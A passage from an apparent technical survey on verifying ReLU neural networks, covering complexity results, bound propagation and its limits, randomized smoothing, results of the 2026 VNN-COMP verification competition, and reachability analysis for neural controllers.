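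*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is still hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. This holds for any threshold and for any input region the specification covers, as long as the region has an interior. But Sälzer and Lange prove that if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time however many inputs there are, because the number of cases is also limited.

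These results are about the hardest networks, and nobody trains a network to encode a logic puzzle. However, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the hard cases do not depend on exact weights and stay hard when a little random noise is added. This differs from the simplex method for linear programming, which is fast in practice despite a terrible worst case because small random changes make its hard cases easy. Soltanalian started from puzzles that are either solvable or so far from solvable that every attempt leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. With m clauses, the maximum outputs of the networks for these two kinds of puzzle differ by at least m/30. He then added random noise of about 0.0005 to every weight, where the weights lie between −1 and 1. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but it is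 smaller than the gap, so the right answer changes with probability at most e^(−m/8).

The size of the gap is essential. In a numerical check, Soltanalian kept the gap fixed while the network grew 128 times larger, and the noise that his bound could tolerate fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085. He notes that his theorem doesn't apply to networks with a fixed number of inputs or few undecided neurons, and that training might produce margins that make verification easy. There is some evidence for this last possibility. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that a mixed-integer solver was fast on networks trained with provable bounds and much slower on normally trained ones.

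### Depth

Extra layers make the bounds looser, because each layer starts with the overestimate from the one before. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate this with a layer that turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). Applying it twice gives (2a, 2b), so the exact values double every two layers. Interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as independent, so its intervals double at every layer. If a and b start in [−1, 1], the true range after ten layers is [−32, 32] and the computed one is [−1024, 1024]. The excess is the wrapping effect, which occurs here because each layer turns the square of possible values by 45 degrees. Multiplying the layers together first would avoid it, but we can't simply do that in a network with ReLUs between the layers.

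The same growth appeared in their experiment with two graphics processors, where using plain intervals for some inner neurons moved the final bounds by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six. If the two extra layers account for the whole difference, each multiplied the error by about 12, though this is a rough estimate because it compares separate networks. A bound that is off by hundreds can't be used to prove that one digit's score exceeds another's by a few points.

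Depth can also make the function itself more complicated. The function 1 − |2x − 1| rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, and two neurons can compute it. Applying it twice gives two peaks, and applying it three times gives four. After 20 layers, a network with one input and only 40 neurons has about a million linear pieces. Froese and colleagues prove that verification is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited. Some deep networks would therefore remain hard to verify even with tighter bounds.

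### Memory

In a plain CROWN calculation on a wide network, the weights and the tables of coefficients take up most of the memory. One of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's test networks has 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. Its weights alone take up about 4 gigabytes, and computing its bounds used almost 27 gigabytes at the peak. The graphics processors in the 2026 verification competition have 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory, according to Ladner and colleagues.

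Branch and bound uses most of its memory for adjustable slopes rather than the network's weights. The program stores a separate set of slopes for every case it processes at the same time, with a slope for each neuron and each output it has to bound. For a six-layer digit classifier, the slopes took about 1.5 gigabytes and the weights only 1.5 megabytes, so dividing the weights between two processors saved no memory. For a larger image classifier, the slopes took over 4 gigabytes and the weights about 95 megabytes.

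A program can save memory by processing fewer cases at a time. The six-layer network needed 212 megabytes with 512 cases per batch and 1,537 megabytes with 4,096. In ten rounds, the smaller batches covered 6,236 cases and the larger ones 49,888. Once a single case fits in memory, the amount of memory mainly affects how long a proof takes. Adding processing power speeds up the work proportionally, but the number of cases can double with each undecided neuron.

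### What bounding each neuron separately can't prove

Some true properties are out of reach of a whole family of fast methods, however much memory and time they have. Take inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1] and the network

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Its maximum is 2. Both sums lie in [−2, 2], so plain intervals give an upper bound of 4. The straight line above each ReLU improves this to

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

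Adjusting the slopes doesn't lower this bound further. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both neurons have input 1, and the triangle around the graph of ReLU allows an output of 1.5 for each, although the true output is 1. Any method that uses only the triangles can't rule out that both outputs are 1.5 at once, so it can't prove that y is at most 2.5.

Salman and colleagues showed that this limit applies to most of the fast verifiers of the time, including zonotopes, CROWN and methods based on a dual problem, which searches for multipliers instead of inputs. They all replace each ReLU separately with a convex region, so none can do better than the best such region allows. The team called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

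They then measured how much the barrier matters by computing the best bound that the family allows for various classifiers of digits and small photographs, which took more than 22 years of processor time. This bound was only slightly better than the one from an existing fast method. The smallest harmful changes that attacks found were 1.5 to 5 times the size that the relaxation could certify. Part of this gap may come from weak attacks, but a gap also remained when they compared the bounds with exact answers from a mixed-integer solver.

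Splitting neurons overcomes the barrier, because ReLU is linear on each side of zero, but it can take a great many splits. Suppose we add up 100 copies of the small network, each with its own two inputs. The maximum is 200 and the bound from the triangles is 300. To prove that the output never exceeds 250, a verifier that splits neurons and bounds the whole sum has to resolve at least 50 copies in every case, which takes at least 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵. A person who notices that the copies don't interact can prove the exact maximum by checking four cases for one copy and multiplying its maximum by 100. The general method is slow here because it doesn't use this structure.

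Methods that use more information about each neuron can also avoid the barrier. In the example, x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least −1, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is at most 1 + x₂. Similarly, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, which is exact. The triangle misses these bounds because it uses only the range of the sum x₁ + x₂, not the ranges of the two inputs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) turns this idea into a fast verifier that proved more than the best method within the barrier could. Semidefinite programming, which also bounds products of neurons, can avoid the barrier too, but Chiu and colleagues describe the full version as impractical above about 10,000 neurons. The tightest possible convex relaxation of a whole network would be exact, but finding it is as hard as the original problem.

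### What plain intervals can and can't do

Plain interval arithmetic also has limits, which depend on whether the network gives the same output for different inputs. The absolute value, for example, equals 1 at both −1 and 1 and stays below 1 everywhere between them. The two-neuron network computes the absolute value exactly, but its interval bound on [−½, ½] is [0, 1], even though the true maximum there is ½.

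According to *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), no choice of weights completely avoids this overestimation. Suppose a ReLU network gives the same output at several inputs, and take the smallest box containing them. There is always another box strictly inside it for which interval arithmetic still reports that output as possible. For example, for every network that computes the absolute value, there is an interval around 0, strictly inside [−1, 1], whose computed range includes 1. The true output on that interval is always below 1, but interval arithmetic cannot prove it.

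The theorem doesn't say how much smaller the inner box is, and a different network can bring it very close to the outer one. Consider

y = 0.1 × (c₀ + c₁ + … + c₉), where cₖ = min(1, ReLU(10x − k) + ReLU(−10x − k)).

This also equals |x| on [−1, 1]. Each term cₖ rises from 0 to 1 as |x| goes from k/10 to (k + 1)/10. The minimum stops overestimates from adding up, because no term can exceed 1 and terms for levels that x doesn't reach stay at 0. On [−½, ½], interval arithmetic now gives [0, 0.5], which is exact. On any interval within [−1, 1], the upper bound is at most 0.05 too high. As the theorem requires, the bound is still inexact on some interval. On [−0.95, 0.95], for example, it is [0, 1] instead of [0, 0.95].

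*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box are within that tolerance of the function's true range on that box. The proof builds the function from many small steps, each with an output between 0 and 1. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to a class of other activation functions, called squashable, and concludes that provably robust networks can be built with any of them.

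Interval arithmetic fails on a trained classifier because of how that network computes its function. Another network could compute almost the same function in a way that interval arithmetic can bound tightly, and certified training aims to find such a network. But the theorems guarantee only that one exists, not that it is small or that training will find it. Even in the example with one input, the network with tight bounds uses 30 neurons, although two are enough to compute the function, and making the error ten times smaller would take about 300.

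### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, from the original network. To classify an image, we make many copies, add independent, normally distributed noise to every pixel of each copy, run the original network on all of them, and return the most common answer. We can prove things about the smoothed classifier without bounding the original network or looking inside it.

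Suppose that a share p of all noisy copies would receive the label "cat", where p is more than half. The smoothed classifier then answers "cat" for every image within a straight-line distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. Moving the image by R moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by R. In the worst case, the "cat" region ends at a flat boundary and the image moves straight towards it. Only the noise in that one direction then matters, and the formula gives the distance at which the share of "cat" answers would fall to one half.

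We can't run the classifier on every possible noisy copy, so we estimate p from a sample. If 10,000 copies all receive the label "cat", we can say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 99.93%. With σ = 0.25, this gives R = 0.80. The certificate covers every image within that distance, including those an attacker would choose, but there is up to a one in a thousand chance that the sample was misleading and the certificate is wrong. In exchange, the method works for networks of any size and design, because it only has to run them. However, it takes thousands of runs for each image, and the guarantee doesn't cover the original classifier.

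The formula for R doesn't contain the number of pixels, so this method might seem to escape the curse of dimensionality. For specifications that limit the change in each pixel, it doesn't. If each of d numbers in an image changes by ε, the image moves a distance of ε√d. As *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) explains, the certified change per pixel is therefore R divided by √d. For R = 0.80, and pixel values from 0 to 1, this gives:

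| Image | Numbers per image | Certified change in each |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.029 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.014 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 0.002 |

In a standard image file with 256 levels per colour, one level is about 0.004, so the certificate for the largest image doesn't cover a one-level change to every number.

A different kind of noise would not help much. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that for a broad class of distributions that add the same kind of independent noise to every pixel, the largest certifiable change per pixel falls at least as fast as 1/√d. Normal noise is within a constant factor of the best this class allows. Noise spread evenly over a cube does worse, since its limit falls like 1/d.

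Stronger noise increases R, but the classifier then has to recognise what is left of the image. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a bound that shows how demanding this is, even for straight-line distance. For all continuous noise symmetric about zero, the certified distance is less than 5L/√d, where L is a length that nearly all the noise vectors stay below if the classifier nearly always gives the same answer. For the largest image in the table, L has to be at least 78 times the distance we want to certify. Some researchers therefore reduce the dimension of the image before they add noise.

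### Why infinitely many dimensions can be easier

Mathematicians can prove theorems about differential equations, whose solutions have infinitely many coefficients, because their proofs don't cut the whole space into boxes, which is impractical even in 784 dimensions. They compute with a finite number of coefficients and use decay to cover the rest, since each further coefficient has less influence than the one before. They also use contraction. The Newton map in a validation theorem pulls nearby points together, and the Lorenz flow shrinks volumes so fast that Tucker's overestimates stayed manageable.

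Neither decay nor contraction is automatic in a trained network, but there is good evidence that training can produce contraction. Chiu and colleagues tested nine networks whose training kept the Lipschitz constants of the layers small, and five whose training did not. One of their comparison methods simply multiplies the constants of the layers together. It certified between 29% and 77.5% of the images for the networks with small constants, and none at all for the others. Four of the fourteen networks show the contrast, with changes limited by straight-line distance:

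| Network | Distance | Not broken by attacks | Product of constants | α-CROWN | Chiu and colleagues' method, with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small constants | 0.3 | 84% | 77% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Photographs, small constants | 0.094 | 55.5% | 39% | 7.5% | 54% |
| Digits, no constraint | 0.15 | 98% | 0% | 3% | 86.5% |
| Photographs, no constraint | 0.125 | 63.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 49% |

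For the first network, one number per layer was almost enough. The calculation took a second and certified 77% of the images, while α-CROWN, which treats every neuron in detail, certified none. This is the closest that network verification comes to the short general arguments used for differential equations. The last two networks also resist attacks, and the best method proved this for most of the images that the attacks failed to break. But it had to follow tilted sets and split neurons, because these networks don't shrink distances at every layer. All the networks are small by current standards, so the results don't show whether the same training would work for a much larger model.

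There is less evidence for decay. Convolutional layers, common in image classifiers, have something similar, because each neuron takes input from only a small window of the image. With windows of 3 by 3 pixels, a pixel shares a window only with others in the 5 by 5 square around it, and Chiu and colleagues use this to leave out most of the terms in their calculation. But later layers combine neighbouring windows until each output can depend on the whole image. No theorem puts a general limit on how much a distant pixel can matter, whereas the second derivative in a differential equation gives such a limit for every coefficient.

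Real photographs may also lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, as researchers often assume. This doesn't help when a specification lets every pixel change independently, because most of the permitted images lie off the surface. Nobody has a formula for the surface, and even if someone did, Froese and colleagues proved that having few dimensions is not enough by itself to make a wide network easy to verify.

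Mathematicians can also make a proof easier by shrinking the region it covers. In a validation theorem, a better approximation allows a smaller radius around it, and in a small enough region the equation is almost linear. Network verification also works best in small regions, because few neurons are undecided when the permitted change is tiny, even if the image has thousands of pixels. But a robustness specification has to cover the changes that might occur in use or that an attacker might make, so engineers can't shrink the region until the proof succeeds. Chiu and colleagues note that as the permitted change grows, the number of undecided neurons rises rapidly and the linear bounds become looser.

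## Which trained networks have been proved to satisfy a property?

Researchers have verified the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, more often than any others. Each of the 45 networks has six layers and 300 ReLU neurons. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

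The 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex set out ten properties for these networks. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when an intruder is more than about 55,900 feet away and flying at less than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at more than 1,145 feet per second. Under Property 3, the network must not answer "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching.

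The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds per check. They checked the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. Three programs completed all of them. One, vibecheck, usually took one to five seconds per check, and took 18 seconds for one of the hardest. Part of the gain comes from graphics processors, which Reluplex did not use.

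| Property | Networks checked | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | 45 | 6 | 39 |
| 3 | 45 | 42 | 3 |
| 4 | 45 | 42 | 3 |
| 5 to 10 | 1 each | 4 | 2 |

Property 2 covers the same situations as property 1 and requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score. In 39 networks it sometimes does, so these networks can advise a turn to avoid a slow aircraft that is miles away. This is probably a nuisance rather than a danger, but testing could easily miss it.

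### The 2026 competition

The competition, VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. Each question, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Anyone may propose a benchmark, a set of related instances whose time limits should total no more than six hours. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Ten of the 13 tools in 2026 used a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor. Teams may choose their own settings.

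A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets 0 for no answer. The organisers then rescale the points so the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. For most instances nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a reported proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. These were the six leading tools, with their places in 2025 as given by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*:

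| Tool | Score in 2026 | Instances settled | Wrong answers | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 | did not exist |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 | 2 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 | 5 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 | 4 |

α,β-CROWN combines the optimised slopes, multipliers and branch and bound described earlier. It proved 59% of the instances, refuted 35% and failed on the remaining 6%. These figures make the field look slightly stronger than it is, because almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark of sentence filters with only about 4,000 weights. Without that benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled 91% instead of 94%.

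The next table gives its results for every benchmark in the main track.

| What the networks do | Weights | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Filter sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Certify that controllers are safe | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Predict the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
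| Recognise slanted digits | 342,000–855,000 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| Steer a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep a drone stable | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Detect malware | 102,000–1.5 million | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Run databases and video streams | 33,000–37 million | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Various tasks, some rewritten to be harder to verify | 13,000–625,000 | 96 | 24 | 0 |
| Encode logic puzzles | 100–35,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
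| Compute random functions of two inputs | 17,000–67 million | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Classify large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Recognise objects in rooms | 466,000–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Plan power flow in a grid | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Generate images of a road | 500,000–68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Test verifiers with hidden counterexamples | 1.7 million | 14 | 45 | 1 (wrong) |
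| Detect objects | – | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Classify photographs into 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classify digits and small photographs | 575,000–1.1 million | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Classify photographs into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classify photographs after certified training | – | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Classify photographs with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

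A smaller second track had six benchmarks with 245 instances, and α,β-CROWN answered all of them, with 91 proofs and 154 counterexamples. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs while two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one instance received contradictory answers. The competition's rules on rounding allowed both answers to stand.

Comparing α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, the deliberately simple tool described earlier, which never splits a problem, gives an idea of how much the more elaborate methods contribute. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to its 1,982. A good attack is therefore usually enough to refute a property, whereas most of the proofs needed something stronger than a single pass of linear bounds.

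Some answers counted as proofs in the competition are not proofs. SobolBox samples the inputs, and its developer acknowledges that its positive answers are unsound. It still earned full marks on two benchmarks because its answers agreed with the other tools' answers.

It's hard to say how much the tools improved in a year. The 2025 competition ranked seven tools on 16 main and nine additional benchmarks. Scores from the two years are not comparable, because they depend on each year's best tool and the benchmarks have changed. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress. The α,β-CROWN team measured one improvement directly, reporting in 2025 that a new way of discarding parts of the problem could cut the running time for verifying the stability of controllers by more than half. The arrival of vibecheck also shows that a strong verifier no longer takes years to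 build.

### The largest networks are not the hardest

Manino (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference*, says that verification scales to models with more than 100 million parameters. His example is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights and 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of it in 2026, but some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, while others allow every pixel to. A slight change to one pixel leaves few neurons undecided. Fifteen of the proofs took about 9 to 26 seconds each. The other three took about 18 minutes each, and no other tool proved more than one of those three.

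The next largest networks have few inputs. One of the image generators has 68 million weights but five inputs. The networks that compute random functions have two inputs and up to 67 million weights, many of which are zero.

Most of the tools failed on one of the smallest networks in the competition, which has 275 weights and models a drone together with its controller. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 80 instances. No other tool proved any of them, though the third-best tool found nine counterexamples.

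Four tools solved all 100 logic puzzles, which were easier than the theory might suggest. The puzzles use the same kind of translation from 3-SAT that is used to prove verification NP-complete, with up to 100 variables and five clauses per variable. They were random and of modest size, so the result doesn't conflict with the theorem, which is about the worst case.

No tool proved a property of the traffic-sign networks. Their designers restricted almost all of the weights to −1 and 1 to save energy, and the neurons use a step function instead of ReLU. The output of an undecided neuron can therefore jump from −1 to 1 after a tiny change in its input, and straight lines enclose such a jump only loosely. The benchmark tests nine images with five sizes of change each, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 combinations. Eight of the nine open cases appear, from the order of the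 results, to involve the smallest change, where the property is most likely to be true.

### Vision transformers

Transformers are harder to bound than ordinary image classifiers because their attention layers multiply computed quantities by each other and divide by sums of exponentials. The competition's vision transformer benchmark has two tiny networks, with two or three layers and three attention heads. The α,β-CROWN team proposed these networks and replaced one standard component with one that is easier to verify. The networks classify small photographs correctly about 60% of the time. The specification allows each pixel to change by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

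The team left out images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and images that a method like plain CROWN could already certify. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 remaining instances, vibecheck proved 111, and PyRAT proved 70.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, at about one second each, and won the benchmark. There are good reasons to doubt this result. ACT proved only 35 of the 200 instances for photographs with 100 classes, where α,β-CROWN proved 127. It also gave wrong answers elsewhere, including seven for the slanted digits. Nobody could have caught such mistakes here, because the team had removed every image with a known counterexample. According to its description, the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's answers may be correct, since these images had survived a strong attack. But until someone checks its method, the 77 instances that α,β-CROWN could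 not prove are better counted as open.

### Certified accuracy

The usual measure of success for image classifiers is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.

The competition's certified-training benchmark uses six networks that Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has somewhat larger ones in 200 classes. α,β-CROWN checked 10,000 test images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

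| Images and permitted change per pixel | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time | Accuracy under a perfect attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5–36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6–35.9% |
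| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8–30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 28.4–32.4% |

The last column follows from the other figures. An attacker can't change the network's answer for an image with a proof, but can always change it for an image with a counterexample. Only the images on which the verifier ran out of time are uncertain. A real attack may be imperfect, so the accuracy measured under it could be higher.

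The wide network in the second row has the lower certified accuracy of the two at 2/255, but it may be more robust, because the verifier left 14% of its images undecided. Better training is therefore not enough to raise certified accuracy if the verifier leaves too many images undecided. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks reached the 1,000-second time limit, and these alone used about 35 days of computing.

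Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved more for small permitted changes than for larger ones. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues used interval training to reach about 50% for changes of up to 2/255 and 32% for changes of up to 8/255. The figures above are 16 percentage points higher for the smaller change and three or four points higher for the larger one.

Training for the guarantee also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Networks trained without it classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 correctly. A network certified at 8/255, a change of about 3% in brightness that people hardly notice, misclassifies more than 40% of the unaltered photographs. Few people would choose such a classifier unless attacks were their main concern.

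### A logistics model with 105.8 million weights

*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) reports verifying a much larger network than most in the competition. The network helps plan transport for Airbus's Beluga cargo aircraft by assigning jigs, the frames that hold aircraft parts, to flights, racks and production schedules. It has 105.8 million weights, 23,840 inputs and 8,210 outputs. The outputs are scores for ten possible actions for each of 821 jigs.

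They sampled ten of 2,336 planning problems and allowed every input to change by up to 0.05, which they describe as a 5% change in quantities such as flight delays and demand. Their program verified four problems and found counterexamples for the other six, taking 2.6 seconds on average.

The paper concludes that the model keeps satisfying its constraints on 40% of the problems. However, its program checks ordinary local robustness, which requires the score of the correct class to stay above every other score. It doesn't check whether the jigs fit on the flight. A plan that stays the same when the delay changes would pass, even though it may break the schedule, while a different plan would count as a failure even though it might be acceptable. The paper also doesn't explain what the one "correct class" is for a network that makes 821 decisions at once.

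This is weak evidence even about robustness. With four successes in ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The paper reports peak memory use of 380 megabytes, but the weights alone take up 423 megabytes at the usual precision.

Deshmukh and colleagues also report that, for one digit classifier, 18% of images were verified for changes of up to 0.01 and 78% for changes of up to 0.08. These figures seem inconsistent, because a proof for the larger range also covers the smaller one, so the share should not rise as the range grows. Until someone explains them, the work shows that bound-propagation software can run on a network of this size, but not that the logistics model has the property its developers care about.

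### What the proved properties cover

Most successes are proofs of local robustness, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin call the most widely studied property. Among the 2025 competition's specifications, Manino counted 13 for the robustness of classifiers, four for the robustness of networks that predict a number, and 11 of all other kinds.

The region around each input can be very small. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 instances in the benchmark for recognising objects in rooms, which models a slight camera movement. The benchmark's description gives a hundredth of a millimetre as an example, and a robot's camera shakes by far more than that. The object-detection benchmark requires only that at least one of the network's many boxes still identify the object, so a network could pass while also reporting objects that aren't there.

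For the sentence filters, the region is a box in a 30-dimensional space. A separate language model turns a sentence into a point in that space, and the box encloses the points for several rewordings of the sentence. The proof starts from these points, so it doesn't cover a rewording whose point is outside the box. Some of the 662 counterexamples may also be points that no sentence produces.

Verification can cover more than small regions around chosen examples. The ACAS Xu properties cover every combination of distance, angle and speed within stated ranges, and an aviation expert can read them and judge whether they are right. Other benchmarks also cover whole ranges of inputs. Some of the database networks predict where a record is stored, and the specification limits their error across ranges of search keys. Some of the networks for aircraft parts must keep their prediction within an expected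 range whenever the sensor readings are within given ranges. The benchmark for safety certificates covers every state that a simple system can be in, and six of its 12 networks passed.

This reply is correct, and these results are the most useful in the field. They are possible because the networks have few inputs, or inputs that each mean something on their own, unlike pixels. An expert can therefore describe a situation by giving a range for each input.

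Even these specifications leave a lot out. Property 1 of ACAS Xu restricts the distance and both speeds to less than a tenth of their ranges each, so it covers less than a thousandth of possible inputs. Property 3 forbids one wrong answer to an approaching aircraft, but a network that recommended turning the wrong way would still satisfy it. Checking new properties can also reveal new faults. In 2026 the competition added 50 questions about whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that an output moves in only one direction as an input increases, and four tools found a counterexample to every one.

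All of these properties concern one answer at a time. Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a sequence of answers and on how the aircraft move between answers.

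## Can a neural network that steers a physical system be verified?

When a neural network steers a vehicle, its output changes how the vehicle moves, and the vehicle's new position and speed become the network's next input. Engineers call this a closed loop. Mathematically, it is a differential equation with a network inside it:

dx/dt = f(x, u), with u = N(x).

Here x is the vehicle's state (such as its position and speed), u is the control signal, and N is the network. The plant model f describes how the vehicle responds. A computer usually reads the state at fixed intervals, perhaps every tenth of a second, and holds u constant in between.

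To verify the loop over a limited time, a program encloses the reachable set, meaning all the states the system can enter from a given set of starting states. Tucker's solver did this for the Lorenz equations, but a program for a closed loop also has to bound the network's outputs.

### One control cycle

Reachability tools repeat the same steps for every reading of the state:

1. Take an enclosure of all possible states at the moment of the reading.
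2. Bound the network's output over that enclosure.
3. Treat u as an unknown constant within those bounds, and enclose all solutions of the differential equation until the next reading. Check that none of the enclosed states is unsafe.
4. Start again from the enclosure at the end of the interval.

For step 3, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) adds u to the state variables, with the equation du/dt = 0. An ordinary rigorous equation solver can then do the rest of the step.

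A simple example shows what can go wrong. Let dx/dt = u and N(x) = −x, with a reading every half second. Each cycle replaces x with x − 0.5x, so it halves the state, and [1, 2] becomes [0.5, 1]. In plain interval arithmetic, however, u lies in [−2, −1], and the new state lies in

[1, 2] + 0.5 × [−2, −1] = [0, 1.5].

The lower bound of 0 combines a state of 1 with the control signal for a state of 2. This is the dependency problem, and it recurs in every cycle. The true width halves each time, while the computed width grows by 50%. After ten cycles, the true width is about 0.001 and the computed width is about 58.

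In a realistic system, the bounds on the network and on the plant are also loose on their own, and each makes the other looser. A wider set of states leaves more neurons undecided, which widens the range of u. This spreads the solutions further apart, so the next cycle starts from a wider set of states. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early tools that combined network analysis with an existing solver often produced large overestimates.

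Giving the solver a formula for u as well as a range helps. Suppose linear bounds show that u = −x + e, with e between −0.1 and 0.1. The next state is then x/2 + e/2, which lies in [0.45, 1.05]. Each step turns a set of width w into one of width w/2 + 0.1, so the width approaches 0.2.

### Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes

Straight-line formulas become inaccurate when the plant bends the set of states. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the remaining error. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, for example,

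eˣ lies in 1 + x + x²/2 + [−0.035, 0.035].

In reachability analysis, the polynomial expresses the current state in terms of the starting state. It can describe curved sets, and terms that come from the same starting state can cancel. The interval bounds everything the polynomial leaves out, including high powers and rounding errors.

Polynomial zonotopes use a similar idea. They extend ordinary zonotopes by allowing powers and products of the shared unknowns as well as multiples. The curve of points (a, a²) is a polynomial zonotope, whereas an ordinary zonotope around it has to include the space inside the bend. Adding or multiplying these expressions gives another expression of the same form. The program overestimates the set when it shortens an expression that has grown too long, or when it replaces a function such as the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped alternative to ReLU, with a polynomial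 and an error bound.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that the choice of polynomial also matters. A Taylor polynomial is most accurate near one point, whereas a Chebyshev polynomial is fitted to a whole interval. For 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1], the enclosure from a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 is 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide. In one test with a damped oscillator, the Taylor enclosure blew up at step 17, while the Chebyshev enclosure lasted all 100 steps. The largest starting set the method could handle was also wider with Chebyshev polynomials, by 11% to 22% for this kind of oscillator and by 5% to 67% for systems with neural controllers. Plain intervals proved none of the six safety properties in the comparison.

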